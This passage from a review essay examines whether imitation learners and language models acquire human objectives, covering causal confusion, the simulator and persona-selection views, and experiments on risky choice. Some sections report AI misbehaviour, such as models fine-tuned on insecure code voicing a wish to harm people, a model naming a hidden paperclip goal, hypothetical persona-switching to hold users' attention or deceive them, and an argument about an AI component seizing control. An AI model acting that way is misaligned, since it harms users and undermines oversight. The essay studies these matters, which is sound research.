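Real people are less regular than this, but a model that copies earlier choices has the same advantage with anyone who stays with an option for long stretches. The problem can arise for any model that, like Centaur, receives a person's earlier choices before predicting the next one.

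### Wrong cause or too little data

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, agree that clones fail in this way but attribute the failure to feedback instead. A clone's first mistake takes it into a situation the demonstrator rarely met, where it is more likely to make another. If it errs with probability ε at each step in familiar situations, the errors over T steps can grow as T²ε instead of Tε. At one error per thousand steps, a hundred-step task could produce an average of up to 10 errors instead of 0.1.

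They argue that the set-ups de Haan and colleagues studied had no hidden common cause, because the record contains all the variables. Cloning should then converge on the demonstrator's policy, given enough varied data and a capable enough network. The driving record, for instance, would contain many moments when the driver starts to brake while the light is still off, and a network that fitted those moments could not depend on the light alone. On this view, the clone fails because it has too little data or too limited a network.

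In support, Spencer and colleagues found that plain cloning from 25 demonstrations came close to the demonstrator on most standard benchmarks. On a two-legged walking task, for example, cloning scored 5,349 and the demonstrator 5,496. But they call these benchmarks too easy to show the compounding errors that occur in real driving, so the result is weak evidence about harder cases. They also concede that if something hidden influences the demonstrator, cloning can fail even with unlimited data.

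Suppose the swaps in the reversal task come at irregular intervals. If the record includes the payoffs, more training favors a model that uses them, because nothing else predicts the switches. But no model can do much better than repeating the last choice if the record contains only choices, however much data it gets. Both camps could accept this, but they disagree about how often real failures happen because the record lacks the information a model needs.

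### Robot policies in 2026

Recent work on robots gives Spencer and colleagues some support. In *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained nearly 200 diffusion policies, which produce actions by gradually removing noise from random ones. Long histories lowered success on some tasks when data were scarce, but the harm shrank as data increased, and the choice of network made a large difference. The researchers add that how far causal confusion applies to diffusion policies still needs rigorous study.

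In some newer policies, actions are too weakly linked to previous actions, the opposite of the copycat's fault. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) found, as Wen and colleagues had, that the actions of older regression-based policies were more strongly linked to the previous action than the demonstrators' actions were. In diffusion policies, the link was roughly 10 to 100 times weaker than in the demonstrations. Training these policies to reconstruct their past actions as well as predict future ones improved their performance.

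Long histories remain a known risk. *Workspace Models* (2026) warns of causal confusion and copying, and *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* (2026) reports that a short history of the robot's own movements helps, while a long, uncompressed one eventually degrades control. Pooling many datasets can also introduce shortcuts, which *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) traces to a lack of variety within each dataset and large differences between datasets.

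Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, call this family of failures a standing hazard because each instance has so far needed its own fix or burdensome queries to an expert. They add an instance that more data cannot solve. In their setup, a small module learns to correct a fixed robot model by predicting the difference between a human operator's action and the model's. They prove that if the module also receives the model's action as an input, this task is equivalent to cloning the operator from scratch. The module can cancel the model's action and substitute its own, discarding what the larger model has learned. Their method leaves that input out. With two hours of human data, it raised the success rate for inserting a plug into a real socket from 10% to 53.3%.

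The same visual history can help a navigation policy at one moment and hurt it at another. In *MOON* (2026), erasing the history just after the policy had left its route raised success from 13.7% to 28.6%, but erasing it while the policy was still on its route lowered success from 76.0% to 48.3%. After a wrong turn, the history was still harmful when it included only images from before the policy left its route, so images of the mistake cannot fully explain the harm.

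Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026), in *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*, tested whether the past guides a choice. A simulated robot takes a block from one of two trays and must later return it to the same tray. They gave the robot's policy two different pasts followed by an identical present. Its movements differed in all 64 pairs, but it chose the right tray for both pasts on every repeat in only 20 pairs. In another task, changing the past altered every movement but never the destination. The policy had earlier completed all 20 ordinary trials of the block-returning task, so its success rate did not reveal the problem.

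### When imitators learn to look for causes

Imitators do not always rely on the wrong cue. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a network by behavioral cloning on an expert that first experiments and then uses what it has found. Each episode had five variables, A to E, with new causal links among them. The expert changed each variable in turn, observed the effects, and then received the name of a variable to maximize.

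In the training episodes, D never influenced E, even indirectly. In the test episodes, D was either the strongest influence on E or lay on the path from the strongest influence to E. The clone experimented, discovered the new link and used it to earn nearly the maximum reward. Its choices matched the expert's strategy better than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating the action that had produced the highest value or following correlations. A copycat could not have done this, because no recorded expert had used that link.

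The result depends on the clone being able to experiment at test time. It did much worse when it could only watch the variables change. The record also has to contain experiments and their results, and it has to be varied. The clone generalized well when trained on 1,277 different causal structures, less well with 428, and poorly with 195. Lampinen and colleagues supplied so many episodes that the clone never saw one twice, which is close to the condition under which Spencer and colleagues expect cloning to work.

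Explanations helped in harder tasks. In one, the rewarded object differed from the others in color, shape and texture, so the choices alone could not show which feature mattered. Clones that also learned to predict explanations mentioning shape later chose by shape when the three features no longer occurred together in one object. Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text, could apply an experimental strategy to a feature that had never determined the reward in its examples, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning. Human text often includes reasons as well as choices, so a language model may avoid some confusions that affect a clone trained only on actions. Lampinen and colleagues nonetheless warn that confounding remains a challenge for passive learners, and that systems that learn by acting will generally develop more robust strategies.

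### A wrong cue or no objective

Suppose a driver's fuel gauge is stuck at half full, so she drives past the last filling station and runs out. Her objective was right, but she relied on a faulty gauge, and she would have stopped if someone had told her it was stuck. A model trained to imitate drivers who refuel when the gauge is low would also drive past, but it need not have any goal that running out of fuel would frustrate.

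Causal confusion does not by itself show that a clone lacks an objective, because a system that was trying to win at Pong could also have learned to rely on the score display and made the same mistakes. Correcting the cue doesn't give the clone an objective. De Haan and colleagues compared rewards to identify the ball and the paddles as the right cues, but the policy they selected did not compare rewards itself. It was still a fixed rule for predicting the demonstrator's moves, now based on those cues.

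The clone that Lampinen and colleagues trained comes closer to having an objective. When the causal links change, it changes its actions to raise the variable it was assigned, which fits the definition of an objective for the length of the episode. The goal is set from outside and changes from one episode to the next, so this behavior isn't evidence of a lasting aim. But it shows that training on recorded choices can produce choices directed at an outcome, and that learning by imitation doesn't rule out having an objective.

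## Language models as imitators of many writers

The clones described so far mostly copied demonstrators with a single task, such as driving or winning at chess. A language model copies millions of writers who wanted different things, and many of them were not recording their own choices. It is therefore less clear whose choices the model reproduces, and whether it also acquires any objective by copying them.

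### From the next word to a choice

A *base model* is a language model trained only to predict text, which it processes as tokens (words or pieces of words). Given the tokens w₁ to wₙ, it outputs a probability for each possible next token, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). To generate text, a program draws a token from those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. In behavioral cloning terms, the text so far is the situation and the next token is the action.

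Suppose a prompt describes Kahneman and Tversky's lottery and ends with "I would take the". Writers have finished similar sentences in reports of what they did, in stories, and in arguments about whether to accept a job offer. A model with a low loss has learned how such sentences tend to continue. If it adds "certain sum", an experimenter records this as a cautious choice.

How text continues can also differ from how people choose. Imagine that only three kinds of document contain the sentence. In survey answers, 80% of writers take the certain sum. In economics exercises 10% do, because the higher average counts as correct, and in stories about gamblers 20% do. A model that can't tell which kind it is continuing has to weight them by how common they are. With weights of 50%, 30% and 20%,

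P(certain sum) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.47

A perfect predictor of this text would take the certain sum less than half the time, although most people surveyed take it. If the prompt looks like a survey form and the weights become 90%, 5% and 5%, the predictor would take it about 74% of the time.

The text used to train language models is a skewed record of human choices. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) lists novels, screenplays, biographies, interviews and newspaper articles among the training material. Novelists write more about dramatic situations, such as romantic rejection or a computer that kills, than about routine choices such as renewing insurance. Advice columnists write about what other people should do. Psychology papers print majority answers, and training on these could make a model's answers more uniform than those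 of the people in the studies.

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) describes a test of this kind of skew using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people on the internet most often answer wrongly. With an ordinary prompt, all the models tested favored wrong answers, and the large models were wrong more often than the small ones. Predicting what people write could well produce this pattern, whereas models optimized to give true answers should have improved with size.

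### One simulator, many characters

Shanahan and colleagues call a base model, together with the program that samples from it, a *simulator*, and the characters it produces *simulacra*. They build on a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus. On this *simulator view*, a character can appear to have beliefs and goals, but the simulator has none of its own.

The view depends on distinguishing the training objective from the characters' aims. In a story about a bank robber, the model's loss is lower if it predicts the arrest that the robber is trying to avoid. During pretraining, the model learns to predict documents that already exist, so its own text has no consequences. Pretraining therefore gives it no reason to prefer one outcome in the world to another.

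Shanahan and colleagues illustrate the view with a game of twenty questions in which the model is supposed to think of an object. When the player gives up, the model names an object that fits its earlier answers. If the player regenerates that reply, the model sometimes names a different object that fits equally well, because it never chose one at the start. They note that a model with hidden notes could write its choice down before the questions begin. They suggest that a model likewise starts with many possible characters and narrows them down as the conversation continues. If a researcher asks the lottery question in ten fresh conversations, the ten answers may therefore come from ten slightly different characters.

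The simulator itself could perhaps have the aim of predicting accurately. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter consider an argument that good prediction requires decisions about where to direct attention, that these decisions must serve a goal, and that a component with such a goal would try to seize control of the world. They reply that the component's decisions would only ever have affected the computation leading up to a prediction. The simplest account of the decisions' effects includes only that computation, so the component would have no reason to act on anything outside it. This theoretical argument against a takeover leaves open whether such a component exists.

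According to *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026), role play and simulation remain the main way researchers approach the question of what a model's "I" refers to. The philosopher David Chalmers offers a variant of this view in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. He argues that people talk to "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, and that each quasi-agent is tied to the memory of a conversation rather than to the network as a whole.

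Other papers draw a warning from the view that language models imitate many writers. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) criticizes studies of scheming by AI systems for describing models as if they had one character, even though a prompt can give them many. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) compares language models with animals. An observer can usually assume that an animal wants food, safety or a mate, and can work out what it believes from its actions. With a language model, both the goals and the beliefs are uncertain, so many combinations of them fit the same behavior.

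### Copying without wanting to copy

Children have objectives even though they copy their parents, but Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, argues that base models copy in a different way. During pretraining, observing that the next letter is "a" directly trains the model to write "a" in that context. A brain can't turn predictions into behavior this directly, because predicting the sounds someone else will make is a different process from moving one's own mouth. People imitate because they want to, whether or not they are aware of it. For example, they are more likely to take up skateboarding if someone they admire does it, and less likely if someone they despise does.

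Copying someone's choice suggests that a person wants something, even if only to fit in, whereas copying by a base model reflects how developers trained it.

Byrnes argues that human-like desires still "come along for the ride" in language models, because they underlie the behavior that the models imitate. Byrnes also finds it implausible that the niceness of language models up to 2025 was merely a front, since people who write nice things are seldom plotting something. Byrnes instead fears future systems that learn mainly from reward. If Byrnes is right, a model can acquire an objective it shares with humans through imitation, so the strong claim that an imitator never has human aims is false.

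A model fitted to people's behavior doesn't necessarily acquire the desires and other causes behind it. For example, weak chess players usually blunder because they overlook a threat, but the chess network Maia-2 copies their blunders without sharing that cause. Byrnes's claim is more plausible for text, because writers often state what they want and why.

### Predicting people by representing what they want

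Andreas makes the main objection to treating language models as mere copiers. Andreas argues that to predict a document well, a model has to infer what its author believes and wants, and use that to predict what comes next.

In a toy demonstration, Andreas invented a world of simple statements and three kinds of author. One kind believes the statements in set A, another believes those in set B, and the third believes everything in both, even where the sets contradict each other. Andreas generated 10,000 short articles, each by one author, and trained a small network to predict them without information about who wrote which. A simple classifier identified the kind of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal activity at the fifth token of a new article. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for the first kind of author, 89% of the samples it generated matched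 that kind.

The network as a whole had no coherent set of beliefs, since its articles contradicted one another. But it could write consistently as one author because it used context to distinguish the pooled authors.

Andreas also describes a network that other researchers trained on the text of 82 million Amazon reviews. One of its units tracked whether the reviewer liked the product and predicted good or bad ratings with 92% accuracy, although the network never saw the ratings. Forcing that unit up or down made the network generate positive or negative reviews.

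The evidence about goals was weaker. On TruthfulQA, a prompt attributing the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised the share of truthful answers from about 38% to 58%, while examples full of conspiracy theories lowered it to below 20%. Describing a goal changed the answers, but the experiment didn't show how the model represented that goal. Andreas acknowledges that all these results concern limited aspects of belief and intention, and that real models infer them unreliably.

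The philosopher Colin Klein doubts that language models reproduce the human process at all. In *What Do Language Models Model?* (2025), Klein argues that human language depends on structures richer than an ordered list, and that transformers, the networks behind most language models, can process ordered lists at best. Klein therefore thinks transformers model a body of text rather than the abilities that produced it. The argument covers only simple models, with examples from the first GPT. Klein also accepts that transformers represent facts about language, and questions only whether they represent them in the same form as people do. A model could therefore represent an author's attitude, as Andreas describes, without working as the author's mind did.

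### Representing a goal and having one

The usual reply to Andreas is that representing a goal is different from having it. A novelist can work out what a poisoner would do next without wanting anyone dead. Byrnes points out that hunters reason about what an animal wants so that they can kill it.

Even when we have to refer to goals to predict behavior, those goals may not belong to anyone. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) considers two people playing a fantasy game as a Ruthless Queen and a bard. The players can predict these characters efficiently only by referring to the characters' mental states, but there are grounds for denying that the characters have minds.

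A hunter can represent what a deer wants, and a novelist what a character wants, but their own desires control what they do. Hunger makes the deer look for food, but the hunter's idea of that hunger doesn't make the hunter do the same. In a language model, the representation of what a character wants can directly influence which token comes next, and producing tokens is all the model does. Byrnes's point about imitation therefore implies both that a base model can copy without wanting anything and that it has no separate desires to stop it from acting on the ones it represents.

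The reply is still persuasive for a base model, because its characters are temporary. If a story mentions that no shop accepts the banknotes, a sensible character will stop wanting the certain 3,000. Within that story, the character's choices fit the definition of an objective. But with another prompt, the same network writes a character who collects worthless banknotes. The objective therefore belongs to a character in a text, and we can infer little from it about the network's choices elsewhere.

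This separation is much weaker for a model that plays one stable character in nearly every conversation. The network may still be able to produce other characters, but this one makes almost all the choices people see. If the character can send email or use a bank account, its choices also have real effects. Shanahan and colleagues concede that the distinction between playing an agent and being one then "starts to look a little moot", but they still deny that the simulator has goals.

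Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for the representations behind such choices. They had two chat models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, repeatedly choose which of two tasks to do. They calculated a score for each task from the choices, then fitted a linear formula that predicts the score from the model's internal activity. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the scores at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen.

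The formula defines a direction in Gemma's activity. Gilg and colleagues pushed the activity along this direction for one task and against it for the other. The probability of choosing the first task ranged from about 1% to about 99%, depending on the sign of the push. A random direction of the same size had no effect, so this direction affects the choice as well as predicting it.

They then asked Gemma to play an evil character. The formula scored harmless tasks 4.52 points higher than harmful ones for the default assistant, but 1.15 points lower for the evil character. A comparison formula that used only a separate model's processing of the text did not show this reversal. Across six such characters, the direction found in the assistant still controlled choices, moving them on average from about 5% to 95%.

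These results count against the idea that a model merely describes its characters' preferences, because an evaluation represented inside the model directly influences what it chooses. They also fit the simulator view in one respect, since Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of a single set of preferences underneath all the characters. The model's evaluations depend largely on the character it is playing, though the characters share some of the mechanism. The experiment covered choices between tasks in chat models, and doesn't show that the choices depend on the outcomes those tasks produce.

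### What post-training changes

After pretraining, developers put a base model through *post-training*, in which they train it further on instructions, human ratings or task rewards. They often reward good answers while penalizing the model for drifting too far from its starting point. If p(y) is the starting probability of an answer y, r(y) its reward and λ the strength of the penalty, the best policy is

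π(y) ∝ p(y) exp(r(y)/λ)

The reward thus reweights answers that the model could already give. Suppose a model chooses the certain sum over the gamble 80% of the time, and developers give the gamble a reward of 1 and the certain sum 0. With λ = 1, the optimal policy gambles 40% of the time instead of 20%. With λ = 0.1, it gambles more than 99.9% of the time. An answer with an initial probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward.

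This resembles Anthropic's account of its assistants. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. A training example is then evidence about what kind of character would give that answer. This would explain why models trained to write insecure code that nobody requested have gone on to express a wish to harm people. The broader change doesn't appear when the training prompts request insecure code, presumably because complying with a request isn't a sign of malice.

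Some of the Assistant's apparent goals also seem to be borrowed from human writing. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, the model named making paperclips as the goal. Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged this goal, which is a stock example in writing about AI takeover.

Other recent findings also suggest that post-training selects from what a model learned in pretraining rather than creating something new. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions in a model's activity linked to character traits form early in pretraining and still steer the model after post-training. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that base models encode emotion just as well as instruction-tuned models do. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026), post-training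 strengthened some effects of describing a persona and weakened others, but mostly left their direction unchanged. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports that models still needed post-training to act on values they had been taught in pretraining.

Byrnes gives made-up figures for a difficult mathematical proof. A network with random weights might produce it with probability 10⁻⁵⁰, a base model with probability 0.1%, and the same model after post-training with probability 30%. Pretraining has then doubled the probability about 156 times and post-training only about eight times. Most of the ability comes from imitation, but eight doublings are enough to turn a rare answer into a common one. If the model now gives that answer because post-training rewarded it, imitation alone doesn't explain the choice. Byrnes adds that as developers do more post-training, it may no longer work mainly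 by selection.

Rewards can also produce an aim that no writer had. Marks and colleagues imagine developers rewarding a model for keeping users engaged. The model might learn to switch characters until it finds one that holds the user's attention. Because it would drop any character that stopped working, its choices would be directed at an outcome, even if none of the characters or the writers they came from wanted attention. Similarly, a model trained to deny knowledge of the 2024 Olympics might switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020, which would deceive the user without any character lying. Both cases are hypothetical, but Leela's self-play shows that reward can produce purposeful behavior without human examples.

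Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a message in the user's voice. The message announced a coin flip to decide between a dice problem, which the model tends to choose, and planning to poison a city's water, which it avoids. The model wrote that the coin landed on the side for the dice problem 88% of the time and on the other side 1% of the time. The preference persisted across many variants of the test, whereas the base model typically gave the two sides about equal odds. Pure prediction of the user's text doesn't explain why the coin would favor the Assistant's preferences. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network itself may have acquired the preferences, or that the Assistant's traits may carry over into other text, and they don't claim to know which.

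The imitation explanation therefore fits base models best. A post-trained model's choices also depend on what its developers rewarded. Rewarding winnings would tend to push the model away from the human preference for a sure 3,000. Consistent with this, Ge and colleagues found that models trained for step-by-step reasoning chose almost like payoff maximizers. Bini and colleagues conjecture that training on human ratings could instead strengthen the human pattern.

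## Experiments that change which human data a model has seen

If a model matches people because it learned from records of their choices, training it on different records should change its choices. The cleanest test would train the same model twice, once on ordinary text and once on text in which people choose differently, and then offer both versions the same lottery. That is expensive, so researchers have mostly changed what a model reads just before it chooses, compared models before and after post-training, or swapped their fine-tuning data.

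### Invented currencies

Ordinary training text contains so much about dollars that it is hard to tell which records a model is drawing on. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) therefore invented two currencies, Tenits and Tanas. They told ChatGPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 that the exchange rate was one to one but that people treated the currencies differently. In half the runs, they told the model that people prefer 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, 26 Tenits to 28 Tanas, and so on. In the other half, they told it the reverse. The model then chose between a coin flip for 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas and a certain sum in one of the currencies.

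Both models favored the certain sum more when it was in the currency people were said to prefer. The stated preference changed the choice in 37.5% of runs when the sum was 10, but in only 17% when it was 5 and taking it would halve the model's expected winnings.

People might have had a good reason to prefer Tenits, so copying that preference isn't necessarily a mistake. In a second experiment, the models instead read that people had chosen 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas and 28 Tenits over 26 Tanas. Anyone who values the two currencies equally would make those choices, so the choices don't imply a preference for either currency. The models still favored the currency people had chosen, about as strongly as before, and ChatGPT-4o inferred a human preference for it in every run.

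Yechiam and Tarabeih interpret this as copying without logical inference. But the prompt began by saying that people treat the currencies differently, and a human reader might also have taken the examples as illustrations of that. Without human participants for comparison, it is hard to know how unusual the mistake is.

### Loss aversion that depends on the report

Yechiam and Tarabeih next offered the models coin flips that paid $6 on one side and cost between $2 and $7 on the other. In some runs, they first told the models about an experiment in which people split evenly over risking $3 and mostly refused to risk more. In other runs, they told the models that most people had accepted any loss up to $6.

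To estimate loss aversion, the researchers divided the $6 gain by the smallest loss a model refused and by the largest it accepted, then averaged the two ratios. Qwen's loss aversion averaged 1.74 after the cautious report and 0.94 or slightly less after the bold one. Copying the reported majority would give almost exactly these values. Someone who will risk $3 but not $4 scores (6/4 + 6/3)/2 = 1.75, and someone who will risk $6 but not $7 scores (6/7 + 6/6)/2 = 0.93. ChatGPT-4o's loss aversion changed less, from about 1.24 to 1.07. Neither model copied a sample of 10,583 people noticeably more than a sample of 43.

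In the last experiment, the models read abstracts of real papers. A 2024 meta-analysis by Brown, Imai, Vieider and Camerer reports strong human loss aversion, averaging 1.96. A 2025 re-analysis of the same data by Yechiam and Zeif reports 1.07, which is not significantly different from no loss aversion. ChatGPT-4o's loss aversion was 1.79 after it read the first abstract and 1.04 after the second. The gap was smaller after it read the full papers (1.52 and 1.08). Qwen's loss aversion differed little between the two abstracts (1.17 and 1.05).

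These results show that reports of human behavior can change a model's choices, even when the report calls that behavior a bias. But the prompt in the last experiment told the models to answer using *only* the information provided, which comes close to asking them to choose as the abstract describes, and a cooperative person might have done the same. All the experiments put the human data in the prompt, so they don't show what a model would learn from training on those data. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

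When ChatGPT-4o had no paper to read, its loss aversion was only 1.09, although its training text must have contained many descriptions of loss aversion. A model can evidently learn about a human habit without adopting it by default. Payoffs also limited the copying. When ChatGPT-4o made all six coin-flip choices together instead of one at a time, the reported human behavior affected its choices only where the gain and the loss were equal.

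### Before and after post-training

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions on Psych-201, a collection of written transcripts from psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. Each model received the transcript of a session up to a participant's response and assigned a probability to that response. Binz and colleagues scored each prediction by its negative log-likelihood.

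Base models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families predicted people better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. The average difference was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason. Both differences are small, but the one for instruction-following grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models were getting better at predicting people. Fine-tuning on human choices had the opposite effect, with Centaur improving by 0.28 standard deviations on experiments outside its training set.

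Overconfidence can't be the whole reason post-trained models score worse. If the only change were that they put too much probability on their most likely answers, those answers would still match people's most common answers as often as before. But they matched human choices less often.

The imitation explanation predicts this pattern. The match is better when a model has trained only on human text, worsens when developers train it for something else, and improves when they add records of human choices. The pattern also counts against Bini and colleagues' conjecture that human feedback makes models' preferences more human, at least as a general rule. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of particular human data, because post-training adds new examples and rewards without removing anything the model has already learned. Binz and colleagues also measured how well models predict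 a person's responses, and a model's predictions may differ from its own choices when a user asks it to decide.

In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) found that the effect of post-training depends on the task. They compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models on 10,050 decisions by people who were bargaining, negotiating, judging a seller's claims or playing simple games repeatedly. The base model's predictions correlated better with what people did in 213 comparisons, and the post-trained model's did in 22. Giving both models the same prompt format reduced the base models' advantage from about ten to one to about five to one.

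In games played only once, the post-trained models won about four comparisons for every one they lost. They also won about two to one on 1,001 choices between lotteries, and they predicted the first round of the repeated games better. Shapira and colleagues suggest that post-training teaches models how people ought to behave, which predicts choices well until players begin to reward and punish each other for earlier moves. In the one-shot games, human choices correlated at 0.62 with the Nash equilibrium, the standard solution in which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. A model can therefore match people better by moving towards the equilibrium, without learning anything more about people.

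The two studies seem to disagree about lotteries, because Binz and colleagues found that post-training hurt predictions in every domain, including risky choice. The studies' different measures may explain this. Shapira and colleagues correlated a model's probabilities with the share of people choosing each lottery, which doesn't penalize a model for being too certain. The Psych-201 transcripts also include the participant's earlier answers, so predicting a choice from them is more like predicting a later round of a repeated game than the first.

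### Swapping the fine-tuning data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, asked which stage of training a model's biases come from. They fine-tuned two models with different pretraining, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and, separately, on the other's. They repeated each combination with three random seeds to measure how much the results varied by chance.

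They then tested the models for 32 cognitive biases. For each bias, they compared answers to a neutral prompt with answers to a prompt designed to trigger it, and scaled the difference to between −1 and 1. A positive score meant the expected human bias and a negative score its reverse. This gave each model a profile of 32 scores.

Models with the same pretraining had more similar profiles than models with the same instruction data. The researchers measured this with a silhouette score, which approaches 1 when models in a group closely resemble one another and differ from models in other groups. Grouping by pretraining gave a score of 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping by instruction data and 0.014 for random grouping. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned showed the same pattern.

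Pretraining therefore seems to matter more than instruction data, although the grouping is still weak at 0.104. Human text also doesn't always produce human biases. On the certainty effect, the bias in Kahneman and Tversky's lottery, the OLMo base model scored 0.00 and its standard fine-tuned version scored −0.13, a small effect in the opposite direction to the human bias. T5 scored 0.09 before fine-tuning and 0.17 after. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the instruction data, most OLMo models stayed negative and most T5 models stayed positive.

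OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, so the experiment can't show that their pretraining text caused the difference. Itzhak and colleagues acknowledge that training models from scratch would have given stronger evidence, but they lacked the resources to do it.

Models trained on old text could help fill this gap. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) introduces TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters trained only on text written up to that year, so its training data excludes prospect theory and the research that followed. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) points to a more closely matched pair in the Talkie release, with one model trained on historical text and another, with the same architecture and training budget, trained on the contemporary web. If both models showed the certainty effect, psychology papers could not be its only source. The effect could still come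 from older writing about risk, which is common in novels.

### A third explanation: shared computation

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Language Models Trained to Do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, trained a model without any human choice data. Their Arithmetic-GPT, with about 10 million parameters, learned from a million computer-generated equations such as 0.5 × 100 = 50. Working out the expected value of a gamble or the discounted value of a delayed payment takes calculations like these.

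After training, they froze the model and gave it each human choice problem written as a sum. They recorded its internal activity for the value of each option and for the difference between the two, then fitted a logistic regression from this activity to the proportion of people choosing each option. The table gives the share of variation in human choices that each predictor explained on problems not used to fit the regression.

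| Source of the predictor | Choices between gambles | Choices between sooner and later payments |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic-GPT, numbers as common as in everyday life | 57.7% | 83.7% |
| Arithmetic-GPT, all numbers equally common | 56.4% | 81.5% |
| Arithmetic-GPT, everyday numbers but no answers and random signs | 38.5% | 68.3% |
| Arithmetic-GPT before any training | 33.1% | 50.4% |
| Llama 3 70B, reading the problems as text | 54.0% | 89.9% |
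| A network trained directly on human choices | 62.3% | 84.9% |

Learning arithmetic raised the score for gambles from 33.1% to 57.7%, not far below the score of a network trained on the human choices. Imitation during pretraining can't explain the gain, because the equations contained no human decisions. The "everyday" number frequencies came partly from debits in British bank accounts, which do reflect human spending, but training with all numbers equally common worked almost as well. A desire for money can't explain the gain either, since the model was trained only to complete equations.

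This suggests a third explanation for a match, *shared computation*. A model and a person may represent a problem in similar ways because solving it requires similar calculations. In the causal diagram, the problem then has one arrow to the human's choice and another to the model's, and the match does not depend on a written record or a common aim.

The internal activity also resembled some human biases. Zhu and colleagues reduced the activity for each number to one dimension and found that probabilities near a half were closer together than those near 0 or 1. Prospect theory describes a similar distortion in people, and the curve parameter was 0.58, compared with 0.61 for people judging gains. Losses had 1.4 times as much weight as gains, which is lower than the classic human estimate.

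However, Arithmetic-GPT never made any choices itself. Human choices entered through a regression with up to 960 weights to fit, which matched them fairly well even when it used an untrained network. As with brain predictivity, a good fit doesn't show that the model would use the information to choose as people do. For example, Llama 3's own choices between gambles explained 14.2% of the variation in human choices, while a regression fitted to its internal activity explained 66.2% of the variation in the same data, or 54.0% on held-back problems.

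A model's choices can also match people's without the expected computation behind them. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) gave 12 models choices between a standard and a premium version of products such as jam. They varied the context, for example whether the purchase was a small treat or an ordinary one. According to a theory from cognitive economics, people give more weight to quality and less to price when buying a treat, so they choose the premium jam.

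All 12 models chose the premium product more often in treat-like contexts, on average more than twice as often. Sun and colleagues then varied price and quality separately for the ten models whose answer probabilities they could read. Sensitivity to both changed in the direction the theory predicts for people in only 26% of the combinations of model and context, about the 25% expected if each sensitivity were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the other. The models made the choices expected of people without the shift in attention that is supposed to produce them, which is evidence against shared computation in this task. As Sun and colleagues note, this result depends on whether the theory describes people correctly. They ran their 140,000 trials only on models.

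### Models that expect people to be rational

A model that perfectly imitated human choices would also make human mistakes. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) asked five models to predict what people would choose in 9,831 pairs of gambles. When GPT-4o reasoned in writing before answering, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with choosing the higher expected value, while the human choices correlated at only 0.48. When GPT-4o was told to make the decisions itself, the correlation was 0.90. When it was asked to predict the choices of monkeys, its answers came closer to what people had chosen.

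The models did reproduce some human judgments about other people. In another task, they had to infer what someone liked from that person's choice of one set of objects over others. GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with those of human participants, who also tend to assume that other people choose rationally. Liu and colleagues point out that much training text has been edited to remove mistakes. The models may therefore have learned how people explain choices rather than how they make them. In that case, they would still be imitating human data, but data that misrepresents how people choose.

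Newer models have not clearly corrected this. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that reasoning models default to maximizing expected gains when given no explicit instructions about the task. Ge and colleagues found that a four-parameter formula predicts the choices of reasoning models almost perfectly, while leading conversational models are considerably harder to predict.

The models look more human on better-known problems. In Pilli and Nallur's (2026) *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, 1,648 people worked through classic decision problems in a chat, after either an easy or a mentally demanding conversation. The wording of a choice and which option was already in place both swayed people's decisions, and the demanding conversation strengthened some of these biases. Models given participants' demographic details and earlier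 dialogue reproduced the biases and their increase under mental load, although their accuracy in predicting individuals' choices varied between problems. The GPT-4 family reproduced these patterns better than GPT-5.

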